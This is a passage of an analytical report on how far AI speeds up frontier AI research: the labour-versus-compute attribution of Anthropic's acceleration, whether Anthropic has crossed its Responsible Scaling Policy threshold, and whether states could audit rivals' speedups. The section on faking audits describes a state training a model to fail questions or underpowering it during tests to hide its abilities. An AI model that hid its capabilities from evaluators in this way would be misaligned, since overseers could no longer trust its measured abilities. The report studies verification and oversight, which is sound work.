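| Labour exponent 0.7 | 70% | 56% |
| Labour exponent 0.9 | 90% | 72% |
| Compute rises only 1.41 times | 71% | 57% |
| Cost of an extra unit doubles whenever compute doubles | 78% | 62% |

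The elasticity makes little difference, so Tadepalli is right about that part of the formula, but the exponents matter much more. Tadepalli considers a labour exponent of 0.9 implausible because, under this formula, a lab that spends its money well divides its budget between labour and compute in proportion to their exponents. Barlark reports that, by Epoch AI's estimates, companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute, which suggests a labour exponent below 0.5 and an AI share of the acceleration below 40%.

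The argument is weaker on the cost of compute. Tadepalli concedes that this cost probably isn't constant, since a lab has to buy more chips or take them from training and customers. It would give up its least valuable uses first, so each further reallocation would cost more. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that AI would reach 80% only if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute. In the formula, that is 80% of the joint gain, or 64% of the whole acceleration. But with the main exponents, a cost increase of just 15% per doubling would bring AI's share up to half.

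Anthropic may also have been slow to move compute into research, though Tadepalli would be "shocked" by this because frontier labs watch their compute allocation so closely. Still, AI's share would reach half if compute had risen by a factor of 1.66 instead of 2. Tadepalli therefore has a good case that AI's direct contribution is well below 80% if METR's figure includes the extra compute, but a much weaker case that it is below half.

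When labour and compute are complements, AI's share of the joint gain also depends on whether the analyst adds AI or the extra compute first. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, AI's share is 46% if AI is added first and 63% if compute is added first, because the extra chips achieve little until there are more ideas to test. About a sixth of the gain comes from having both, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

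### Compute bought because of AI

Tadepalli and METR could even agree on every fact and still report different shares. Suppose AI makes a lab's researchers three times as productive, and the lab triples its experiment compute for that reason alone. Algorithmic progress becomes three times as fast. There are at least two reasonable ways to imagine this lab without AI:

| Counterfactual | Pace without AI | AI's multiplier | AI's share of the acceleration |
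|---|---|---|---|
| The lab loses AI but keeps the extra chips | 3^0.45 = 1.64 | 1.83 | 55% |
| The lab never had AI, so it never bought the extra chips | 1 | 3 | 100% |

The first row shows what would happen if the lab's AI stopped working tomorrow, and the second shows how much faster research has become because AI exists. A safety team worried about the pace of progress would probably want the second, since the team must cope with all of the acceleration, whichever input produced it.

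A government considering a limit on experiment compute needs a different comparison, in which the lab keeps its AI but loses the extra chips. The lab's pace would fall from 3 to 1.83, removing 45% of the acceleration. AI can be responsible for 100% of the acceleration and the chips for 45% because most of the gain needs both. Tadepalli concludes that compute's role strengthens the case for restricting it, and this holds even if the lab bought the compute because of AI.

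Real purchases are harder to classify than those in the example. Revenue from Claude lets Anthropic buy more chips. A human-only baseline for research still allows the company to sell its models, so chips it would have bought with that income anyway belong in the baseline. Anthropic also needs chips to run more agents. That spending is on compute, but the agents' work counts as labour in Greenblatt's formula.

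### Comparing with what staff report

Cotra calculates that if AI doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must now be speeding up researchers about tenfold, close to the 12x that staff informally report. The match would be strong evidence that AI caused the doubling if both numbers were reliable and neither depended on that claim.

But Cotra assumes that AI caused the doubling, so the calculation can't show that it did. Cotra also assumes that computing power stayed on its old trend. If compute rose in step with labour, as Tadepalli argues, a 2.5-fold increase in algorithmic progress needs only a 2.5-fold acceleration of labour. Diminishing returns would raise this, but only to about 3.2 in the earlier invented example, compared with 10 when labour alone has to produce the increase. The staff figure would then be nearly four times too high.

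Under the same formula, a true 12x with matching growth in compute would make algorithmic progress 12 times as fast, which is far faster than either METR or Cotra suggests. So if the 12x is accurate, Anthropic must have expanded its experiment compute far less than Tadepalli's main case implies.

Both numbers are also so uncertain that it is easy to find agreement between them. The two corrections for overconfidence described earlier would reduce the staff reports' 12x to 8.1x or 2.1x, so almost any result Cotra calculated between 2x and 12x would have matched some version of the reports. The reports add little to METR's own judgement, which already drew on employee surveys and interviews.

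### Data that would narrow the range

The most useful data would be a monthly record of how much compute Anthropic used for final training runs, experiments and AI agents, with separate figures for each, starting well before October 2025. This would show directly whether experiment compute had risen above its earlier trend. Anthropic has proposed that labs report how they allocate compute and how much of their R&D AI does, and has published a snapshot of its own figures. A snapshot can't show whether growth has sped up, so Anthropic would need to release the earlier figures too.

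Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log and classify every job on their chips and have an independent auditor verify the totals they disclose. In their example, 64% of a company's compute goes to "capabilities R&D". That category combines experiments, training and some of the work of internal agents, so estimating how much of the acceleration is due to AI would require the more detailed logs. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned a simpler check of how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped it before METR reached a conclusion.

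Comparing staff numbers by role with the earlier hiring trend would help test the claim that hiring was the main cause of the acceleration. Records of what research teams gave up to get more compute would show how much more they had to give up for each further increase, which could help determine whether AI's share is above or below half.

Anthropic could also randomly give some teams a new model, some extra compute, some both and the rest neither, then compare how much each group improved its algorithms. If the new model helped little without extra compute, the two would be strong complements. If it helped nearly as much without extra compute as with it, labour would matter more than Tadepalli's main case assumes, and METR's 80% figure would be more plausible.

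## Has a company already crossed a threshold stated as a speedup?

Anthropic is close to such a threshold and may already have crossed it. In early November 2026, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress. METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July. The disagreement over whether a threshold has been crossed is partly about the evidence and partly about what Anthropic's wording requires.

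### What the thresholds compare

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Since 8 July, Anthropic has had two ways to meet its threshold for automated R&D. One is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

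- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities, compared with both the rate it would expect and the fastest it has sustained without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

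The earlier rate must have lasted for at least three generations of models. Doubling it means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a lab triples both its training compute and its algorithmic efficiency each year, so its effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If training compute still grew threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient each year. That is three times the earlier rate of algorithmic progress, since 27 is 3³.

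Anthropic's first condition combines a counterfactual baseline with a historical one, and progress has to be double both. Suppose a lab now makes 24 units of progress a year with AI, and meets the other conditions:

| The lab's situation | Expected pace without AI | Fastest earlier pace | Multipliers | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas have become harder to find | 10 | 16 | 2.4 and 1.5 | No |
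| The lab has bought many more chips | 16 | 10 | 1.5 and 2.4 | No |
| Little has changed apart from AI | 12 | 11 | 2.0 and 2.2 | Yes |

Anthropic revised the threshold in July partly to settle cases like the one in the first row. The company argues that progress may well continue at the same rate if AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes, and that the threshold is meant to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement". That is reasonable if the worry is runaway acceleration, but it also means a lab could depend on AI for most of its progress without crossing the threshold this way.

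OpenAI and Google DeepMind have used simpler historical baselines. In OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, one sign of the most serious level of AI self-improvement was a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework referred to a substantial acceleration from the 2020–2024 pace and gave a doubling as an example.

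These baselines don't require anyone to imagine today's lab without AI, though someone still has to judge whether AI caused the acceleration. The thresholds are also far apart, since a lab that became 2.5 times as fast would pass Google DeepMind's example but reach only half of OpenAI's fivefold speedup. Companies can also change these documents quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

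### What Anthropic said during 2026

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating R&D. METR agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence. Apart from its criticisms of the staff survey, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked a substantial acceleration of AI research before full automation.

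Anthropic addressed acceleration more directly in April, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The company estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of perhaps 40x, ten times the current level. Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the required uplift at about 5x, and understood a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, to imply about 8x. Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish the reasoning behind its estimate or let outsiders review it privately.

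The example in Anthropic's policy makes its April estimate look a little less extreme. In that example, algorithmic progress has to triple, which would take a 40x labour acceleration if the labour exponent were about 0.3, or 7.4x with Greenblatt's preferred exponent of 0.55.

Anthropic also argued in April that even if AI had caused the recent acceleration in its models' scores, the AI responsible was an earlier model, so the acceleration was little evidence about Mythos Preview. Greenblatt thought this reasoning was backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

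The next risk report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D as low. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found that Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before, partly because models had reached the top of the company's best task-based tests. Such tests can no longer measure further improvement.

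Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would have without AI. This comparison with a human-only baseline is only one of the two in the policy.

METR also read the private version of the August report, which was less certain. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Since one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

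In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning threshold by then. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before models are likely to cause a catastrophe.

Estimates kept rising during the autumn. Mowshowitz reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 included a speedup estimate of at least 1.5x. Later estimates were 1.7x and 1.9x. These figures may not measure quite the same thing, but all of them are below 2x, and the latest is close to it.

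Anthropic made the statement to investors in early November, in the document for its share offering. It did not say it had met the threshold, but the statement is much less reassuring than the April estimate. Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about things that may never happen, so the wording doesn't show how likely Anthropic thought that was.

### The case that Anthropic has crossed it

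Cotra compared METR's October assessment with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seems to have crossed the threshold already, because METR found that progress had roughly doubled and credited most of the current acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

The policy's wording helps Cotra's case because it only has to be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. METR's guess that AI causes 80% of the acceleration easily meets that standard, and even Tadepalli's lower figure of 44% arguably does. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, which supports the third condition.

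In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic applied a stricter test than its policy requires. The company said it had seen no *sustained* doubling that it *could attribute* to AI. The policy requires only that the attribution be plausible, and it sets no minimum duration for the doubling, although the earlier rate must have lasted for three generations of models. Anthropic also meets the condition if it expects a doubling it has not yet observed. "May imminently meet" is weaker than "expect to meet", but a company very close to the threshold would presumably give a doubling a substantial probability.

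### The case that it has not

Anthropic's main reason for doubt in the private report was that its estimate was probably too high. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, later agreed with many of METR's conclusions. But according to Brinsa, McCandlish said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. Brinsa also reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI.

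METR's baseline also differs from the one in the policy. METR compared the past year with the average pace between March 2024 and October 2025, whereas the policy uses the fastest pace Anthropic sustained without significant help from AI. METR warned that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look too large. Suppose scores rose by an average of 15 points a year in the earlier period and 28.5 since, which is 1.9 times as fast. If the fastest sustained pace was 17 points a year, the multiplier would be only about 1.7.

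The error could also go the other way. Researchers were already using AI in 2024 and 2025, so some of the progress in that period may have come with significant help from AI. If the fastest pace without such help was 13 points a year, the multiplier would be 2.2. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by naming the three or more generations of models it uses as its baseline and publishing their rate of improvement.

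Progress must also be double the pace Anthropic would expect today without much help from AI. If extra chips and staff would have sped up research anyway, a doubling compared with 2024 isn't enough. METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to "aggregate capabilities", which could reasonably include work that is harder to score.

Cotra's reading of the second and third conditions is persuasive. The first condition is much less certain, because the best public estimate is slightly below 2 and uses the wrong baseline, which could bias it in either direction. The evidence that Anthropic redacted may not settle the matter, since METR's staff saw it and still wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

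### How sure does the company have to be?

An estimate of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold of 2, but METR's 95% confidence interval for the acceleration runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat that interval as a rough guide to probabilities, the true figure is about as likely to be above 2 as below it. Whether the company has crossed the threshold then depends mostly on how sure it has to be that the figure is above 2.

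The table shows the central estimate at which a company would have to declare a crossing under each standard of proof. It assumes the estimate's error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the same overall width as METR's interval.

| The company declares a crossing when it is | Central estimate needed |
|---|---|
| At least 10% likely that the true figure exceeds 2 | 1.6 |
| More likely than not | 2.0 |
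| At least 95% likely | 2.6 |

A cautious company would therefore declare a crossing at 1.6, while one that wanted firm proof would wait until 2.6. The real gap is wider because METR's interval leaves out uncertainty about how to analyse the scores.

Anthropic's policy doesn't state a probability for the doubling. In August, the company seems to have told the public whether its central estimate was above 2, while METR asked whether a crossing was plausible. Both could be right about the same data. But readers can't tell from "not yet by a factor of 2" whether the estimate is 1.2 or 1.97, or that the company considered a higher figure plausible. Anthropic could have conveyed both by giving a central estimate with a range.

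### Who decides, and what happens next

Anthropic wrote the threshold, holds most of the evidence, and decides whether it has crossed. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer approve each risk report and make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. The company revised the threshold on 8 July, a week before the end of the period covered by the August report. It explained the change publicly, and there is no sign that it made the change to avoid crossing, but outsiders have to take more on trust when a company changes a threshold it is approaching.

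Anthropic's incentives are mixed. A high estimate could bring new safety work and political scrutiny, but it might also impress investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. The company also chose to invite METR in and let it publish a conclusion less favourable than Anthropic's own.

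Crossing the threshold would not automatically stop development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that earlier versions of the policy tied capability levels to required safeguards and included a commitment to pause. In the current version, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

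For this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and better ways of finding weaknesses in their safeguards. It also plans to keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and use AI to search them for problems. The recommendations for the industry are more demanding. A developer should make a strong case that even top-tier states, or its own chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own.

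Anthropic commits to delaying development in some circumstances. If it has or will soon have a model past the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. It will also wait if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Neither commitment applies if a competitor is close behind with weak safeguards.

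The most definite consequence of crossing the threshold is outside scrutiny. If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed it, and Anthropic has removed important information from the public risk report, it must give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete version. It will ask for public comments within 30 days. METR's review of the August report appeared 113 days after the period it covered. In 113 days, a lab moving at twice its old pace would make more progress than it used to make in seven months.

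METR did that review as part of its wider assessment. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could also have requested an external review of the August report, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

The review is compulsory only once Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold. An outside opinion would be especially useful when the estimate is 1.97, but Anthropic can avoid having to seek one by concluding that the figure is below 2. Requiring a review as soon as a crossing is plausible would solve this problem, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding requirements.

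## Could one state audit a rival's speedup?

A state could probably tell that a rival's AI research had sped up a great deal, but not whether AI had made it 1.7 or 2.4 times as fast. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, and still would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Inspectors from a rival state would get less access, and their hosts would have good reasons to mislead them. The inspectors could more easily check simpler things, such as how many chips a project has.

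### The deterrence proposal

The question matters because some strategists expect states to attack AI projects that look too dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no major power would let a rival become the only owner of AI vastly better than people at nearly everything. The rival could use that AI to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. They predict that other states would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that each state would hold back because it expected this. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate.

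They describe increasingly severe actions. A state would start by spying on developers' messages and devices. It might then secretly sabotage a training run or make chips fail more often. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, physical strikes on the same targets, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterring, among other things, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with no people involved. Its example is an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The paper distinguishes a recursion from today's AI-assisted research, so a lab whose staff work twice as fast with AI has not started one. But a state that waited until a rival had fully automated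 its research might have very little time to respond. A rise in the rival's speedup multiplier could warn the state earlier, if it could measure that multiplier.

### Critics of deterrence

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because everyone knows when a nuclear attack has happened. AI research speeds up gradually, and a lab with a multiplier of 2.1 looks much like one with a multiplier of 1.9.

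*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds the condition that there must be some level of progress that rivals can detect and stop early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. A speedup multiplier is poorly suited to this because it takes so long to measure. METR's estimate for Anthropic used about a year of scores, and in that time a lab moving at double its old pace makes as much progress as it used to make in two years.

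*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably slow AI down rather than stop it permanently, and could lead to military escalation. If states learned to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, they could threaten each other only with missiles, which would be far more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if a rival's project seemed to endanger their survival. On this view, the useful task is to make the standoff stable. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states agree in advance what each step on the ladder means, build data centres far from cities, and promise not to fortify them. It also argues that fortification probably would not work, because an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and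 hackers and disloyal staff could still get at it. It recommends using the standoff to buy time for states to agree on verification, rather than expecting sabotage to hold AI back for ever.

The paper's answer to the problem of the red line is weaker. It lists defining thresholds and watching rival projects among its "wicked" problems, which have no lasting technical solution. It suggests that the threat of sabotage could persuade states to accept inspections, so that they don't have to rely on spying alone, but inspectors would then need something to measure.

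### How an unwilling state could fake the result

A state that fears sabotage wants its research to look slow. This makes cheating easier than on most tests, because getting a low score takes much less skill than getting a high one.

To run a randomised trial, inspectors would need the rival's researchers to do some of their work without AI. METR struggled to find developers who would agree to this for $50 an hour. A government could order its researchers to take part, but they would know which result it wanted and when they were using AI, so they could slow down when they had it. Suppose AI halves the time their tasks take, a multiplier of 2. If they took 30% longer than they needed whenever they had AI, the tasks would take 65% as long as without it, and the trial would show a multiplier of 1.54. The government could also enter only the people and tasks that AI helps least, or give participants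 an old model.

Survey answers are even easier to fake, since managers can tell staff what to say. Inspectors would have to choose whom to interview, speak to them in private, and protect anyone who contradicted the official account. But foreign inspectors can't do much to protect staff who remain in the country after the inspection.

Stolen messages would be more candid. Hendrycks and colleagues think a spy could penetrate most AI companies by exploiting a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. But sincere people can be wrong, like the developers in METR's first trial who thought AI had sped them up. METR found that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret the company's internal evidence, and a spy who stole all of it would have the same difficulty.

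Code records are harder to alter secretly. Version-control software gives each change a digital fingerprint that depends on the changes before it, so an inspector who had copied the fingerprints earlier could detect later edits to the record. But a state could hide a second codebase or credit AI-written code to people. Even a company that wants an accurate count can't trace every line. Anthropic acknowledges gaps in its system for attributing code, and some of the lines it doesn't credit to Claude came from other software, not people. An accurate count might still leave the speedup uncertain, since Anthropic's eightfold increase in code led to speedup estimates from 1.6 to 2.8.

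To compare old and new rates of improvement, inspectors would need to test the rival's best model, but the rival could hide it. In December 2026, Anthropic published charts that included three internal models, from August, September and November. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* that Anthropic had released none of the three, and that the November model scored well above its best public one. Anyone who judged Anthropic by its public models would have underestimated its capabilities.

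A state could also submit its best model for testing after training it to fail certain questions, or give it too little computing power during the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that auditors could give a model extra training to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. They would need a copy of the model or control over the computers running it to do this, and few states would allow a rival to have either.

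The state could lower its measured speedup by changing the baseline, without altering its current scores. Suppose a lab's scores used to rise by 15 points a year and now rise by 36, a multiplier of 2.4. If the state instead picks earlier years when scores rose by 18.5 points a year, the multiplier drops to 1.95. A treaty could prevent this by fixing the comparison years and storing the old models with a neutral body, but that wouldn't work for a human-only baseline, because nobody can observe one.

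Finally, a state could admit that its research had sped up but attribute the speedup to extra chips. Suppose a treaty limits AI's own contribution to a factor of 2, and a lab is now progressing 2.4 times as fast. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, which is METR's guess for Anthropic, its contribution is 2.4^0.8, or 2.01, just over the limit. With Tadepalli's figure of 44%, the contribution is 2.4^0.44, or 1.47, well under it. METR and Tadepalli reached these different figures while trying to get the right answer, so a government trying to avoid it would have plenty of room to dispute AI's share.

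### Mistakes without cheating

Suppose instead that nobody cheats. Two states agree on a limit of 2 and measure their progress as METR measured Anthropic's, with a 95% confidence interval that Bot Mutiny reports as 1.5 to 2.8. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so on a logarithmic scale the standard error is

ln(2.8 ÷ 1.5) ÷ 3.92 = 0.16

This is approximate, because METR's interval extends further above its central estimate than below it.

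A state with a true multiplier of 1.7 is under the limit of 2 by ln(2 ÷ 1.7), or 0.163, which is about one standard error. If errors follow a bell curve, about 15% of its readings will be above the limit. For a state with a true multiplier of 2.4, which is over the limit by 0.182, about 13% of readings will be below it.

The real errors would be larger, because METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the scores. Nobody knows exactly how much larger they would be, so the last column of the table assumes a standard error of 0.3.

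| True multiplier | Chance of a reading on the wrong side of 2 (standard error 0.16) | The same chance (standard error 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.4% | 8% |
| 1.7 | 15% | 29% |
| 2.4 | 13% | 27% |
| 3.0 | 0.6% | 9% |

The measurement can usually distinguish a speedup of 1.3 from one of 3, but it is unreliable near the limit. Frequent audits could even hurt a state that obeys the rules. If inspectors made four independent measurements a year and treated any reading above 2 as a violation, a state at 1.7 would have nearly a 50% chance of failing at least once. Averaging the four readings would cut the risk to about 2%. In practice, the readings would share many models and the same method of analysis, so averaging would help less.

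False alarms also matter more when violations are rare. Suppose nine in ten audited projects have a true speedup of 1.7 and one in ten has a true speedup of 2.4. With the smaller error, about six in ten readings above 2 would come from projects within the limit.

A false alarm could lead a state to sabotage a project that had kept to the agreement. The victim might retaliate, and other states would learn that keeping to the agreement doesn't protect them. A missed violation gives the rival extra progress. At 2.4 times the old pace, it makes 2.4 years of progress in a year, when the agreement allows only two. That 0.4-year lead could grow quickly if faster research speeds up research further.

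The states could reduce false alarms by ignoring readings below 2.5. A project at 1.7 would then trigger an alarm only about 1% of the time, but a project at 2.4 would escape detection about 60% of the time. Cheating could also help a project escape detection. If the state at 2.4 lowered its results by a fifth, its readings would centre on 1.92, and it would pass about 60% of audits under the original limit instead of 13%.

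With errors this large, a reading slightly above 2 gives a state good reason to ask for an inspection, but it is far too weak to justify attacking a data centre.

### What outsiders can see

A state can learn a lot without its rival's permission. Anyone can test the rival's released models, and governments can photograph data centres from space, track chip sales, estimate power use and read job advertisements.

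*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why such evidence was so useful when AI improved mainly through larger training runs. Those runs needed huge amounts of scarce chips and energy, which regulators could track, and their size roughly predicted what the next model could do. Size is now a weaker guide to capability. 机器之心 reports that, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders often assumed they had used more. A government looking for an enormous training run could have missed some of the year's most important models.

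None of this evidence isolates AI's contribution. Public scores can rise faster for other reasons, as they did around April 2024, a change that Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* connects with reasoning models. From above, a data centre looks much the same whether its chips are answering customers' questions or running thousands of AI systems that do research. A lab may stop advertising jobs because it has automated its research or because it has run out of money.

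In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose more direct indicators, including how researchers spend their time and the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than staff. If a lab used to spend $7 on chips for every $3 on staff and now spends $9 for every $1, AI may be replacing its researchers. But the share would also change if chips became more expensive or the lab bought more of them without replacing anyone. Outsiders would need the lab's accounts to calculate the share.

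### What inspectors could check

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that states would find AI much harder to monitor than other weapons-related technologies, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and chips have many legitimate uses. Developers would also be extremely tempted to cheat, since one that secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. Anthropic adds that even detecting a violation would be hard, and that verifying compliance is a higher standard still.

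The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is one encouraging precedent. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and inspected each other's sites. Anthropic cites the treaty as evidence that verification can work for complex technologies, but warns that such arrangements took decades to build and that there won't be that much time for AI.

Inspectors would be most effective at checking physical objects. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using satellite images to find undeclared data centres and tamper-evident cameras to confirm that declared chips stay where they are. The time a chip's signals take to reach known landmarks could also show its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. Changes to a chip's built-in software could restrict which other chips it connects to, or prevent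 it from training models without permission.

These checks would work best for large sites with known chips. A state could evade some of the checks by spreading its research across many small sites, renting computers abroad, or making its own chips without the tracking software. The paper doesn't claim that the checks would be perfectly secure.

Inspectors would find it harder to check what the chips are doing, because they would need to read code and training data, which are among a lab's most closely guarded secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect them on site and report only whether the facility is building forbidden models. They call this speculative but increasingly plausible. The host would have to trust the AI not to leak its secrets, and the inspectors would have to trust the host not to tamper with the AI. The AI would also need a rule whose violations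 are fairly clear. It could check whether a training run exceeded a certain size, but it would be no better than METR at estimating how much progress a lab would have made without AI.

Sabotage makes inspection harder too. A list of a rival's chips and the software they run helps an inspector verify an agreement, but an attacker could also use it to choose targets. If inspectors find that a project has slowed down, the rival may have obeyed the agreement, run into technical trouble, or suffered a secret attack. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which makes sabotage easy to disguise. Even the rival might not know whether it had been attacked.

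### Limits on computing power

A limit on computing power does not require a human-only baseline. Inspectors don't have to know why research is moving quickly if they can restrict something it needs.

Larsen and Dean's system of audited chip logs could enforce such a limit. Each entry would show who ran a job, for how long, and with what code and data. AI and human reviewers would then decide which jobs improved AI capabilities. A company might publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had not counted as capabilities research.

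Larsen and Dean give the example of a company cutting capabilities research from 66% of its computing power to 20%. Under Greenblatt's formula, with a compute exponent of 0.45, algorithmic progress would fall to (20 ÷ 66)^0.45, or 58% of its former pace. It would probably fall further, because part of the lost computing power would have run AI researchers.

According to the paper, the basic plan probably couldn't withstand a company determined to cheat. The company could run experiments on computers outside the log, or label capabilities research as something else. The paper estimates that with additional checks, auditors could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to evade the rules. If this means 6% of all computing power, a company with a 20% limit could secretly use 26%, or 1.3 times its allowance, which would speed up its algorithmic progress by about 13%. That is much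 smaller than the difference between a speedup of 1.7 and one of 2.4. However, the 6% is the paper's own estimate, and auditors would need far more access than a rival state is likely to give them.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define what a company should count as capabilities activities. They would rather include some harmless work than leave out work that makes AI more capable. The simplest and safest definition covers everything an AI company does, but then the company couldn't use its remaining chips for safety research or customers. Rival states might still prefer that definition, because their inspectors could count chips without reading any code.

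The main weakness of a compute limit is that researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after two years a lab can do work that would once have required nine times as many chips. AI systems that do research could speed this up. States would have to keep lowering the limit, and they would need a rough idea of how quickly algorithms were improving to decide how far to lower it.

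### Limits on pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested limiting a property of the models themselves. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their models by pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict text, before its developer trains it to solve problems or act as an assistant. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of

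−ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this model's perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative abilities when their loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70 on OpenAI's test. He wants developers to agree on limits they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI better. The measure works "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*), so nobody has to estimate how fast people would have reached the limit without AI.

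Loss can misrepresent the pace of research, though. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. An inspector who took this as a sevenfold speedup in research might overlook earlier progress that loss doesn't measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI improved its models greatly in between, mainly through later stages of training. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact, and that OpenAI used only a small amount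 of test data.

The recent pace also leaves little time for negotiation. At 0.156 a year, loss would fall from 0.70 to 0.68 in less than seven weeks, compared with about eleven months at the old rate.

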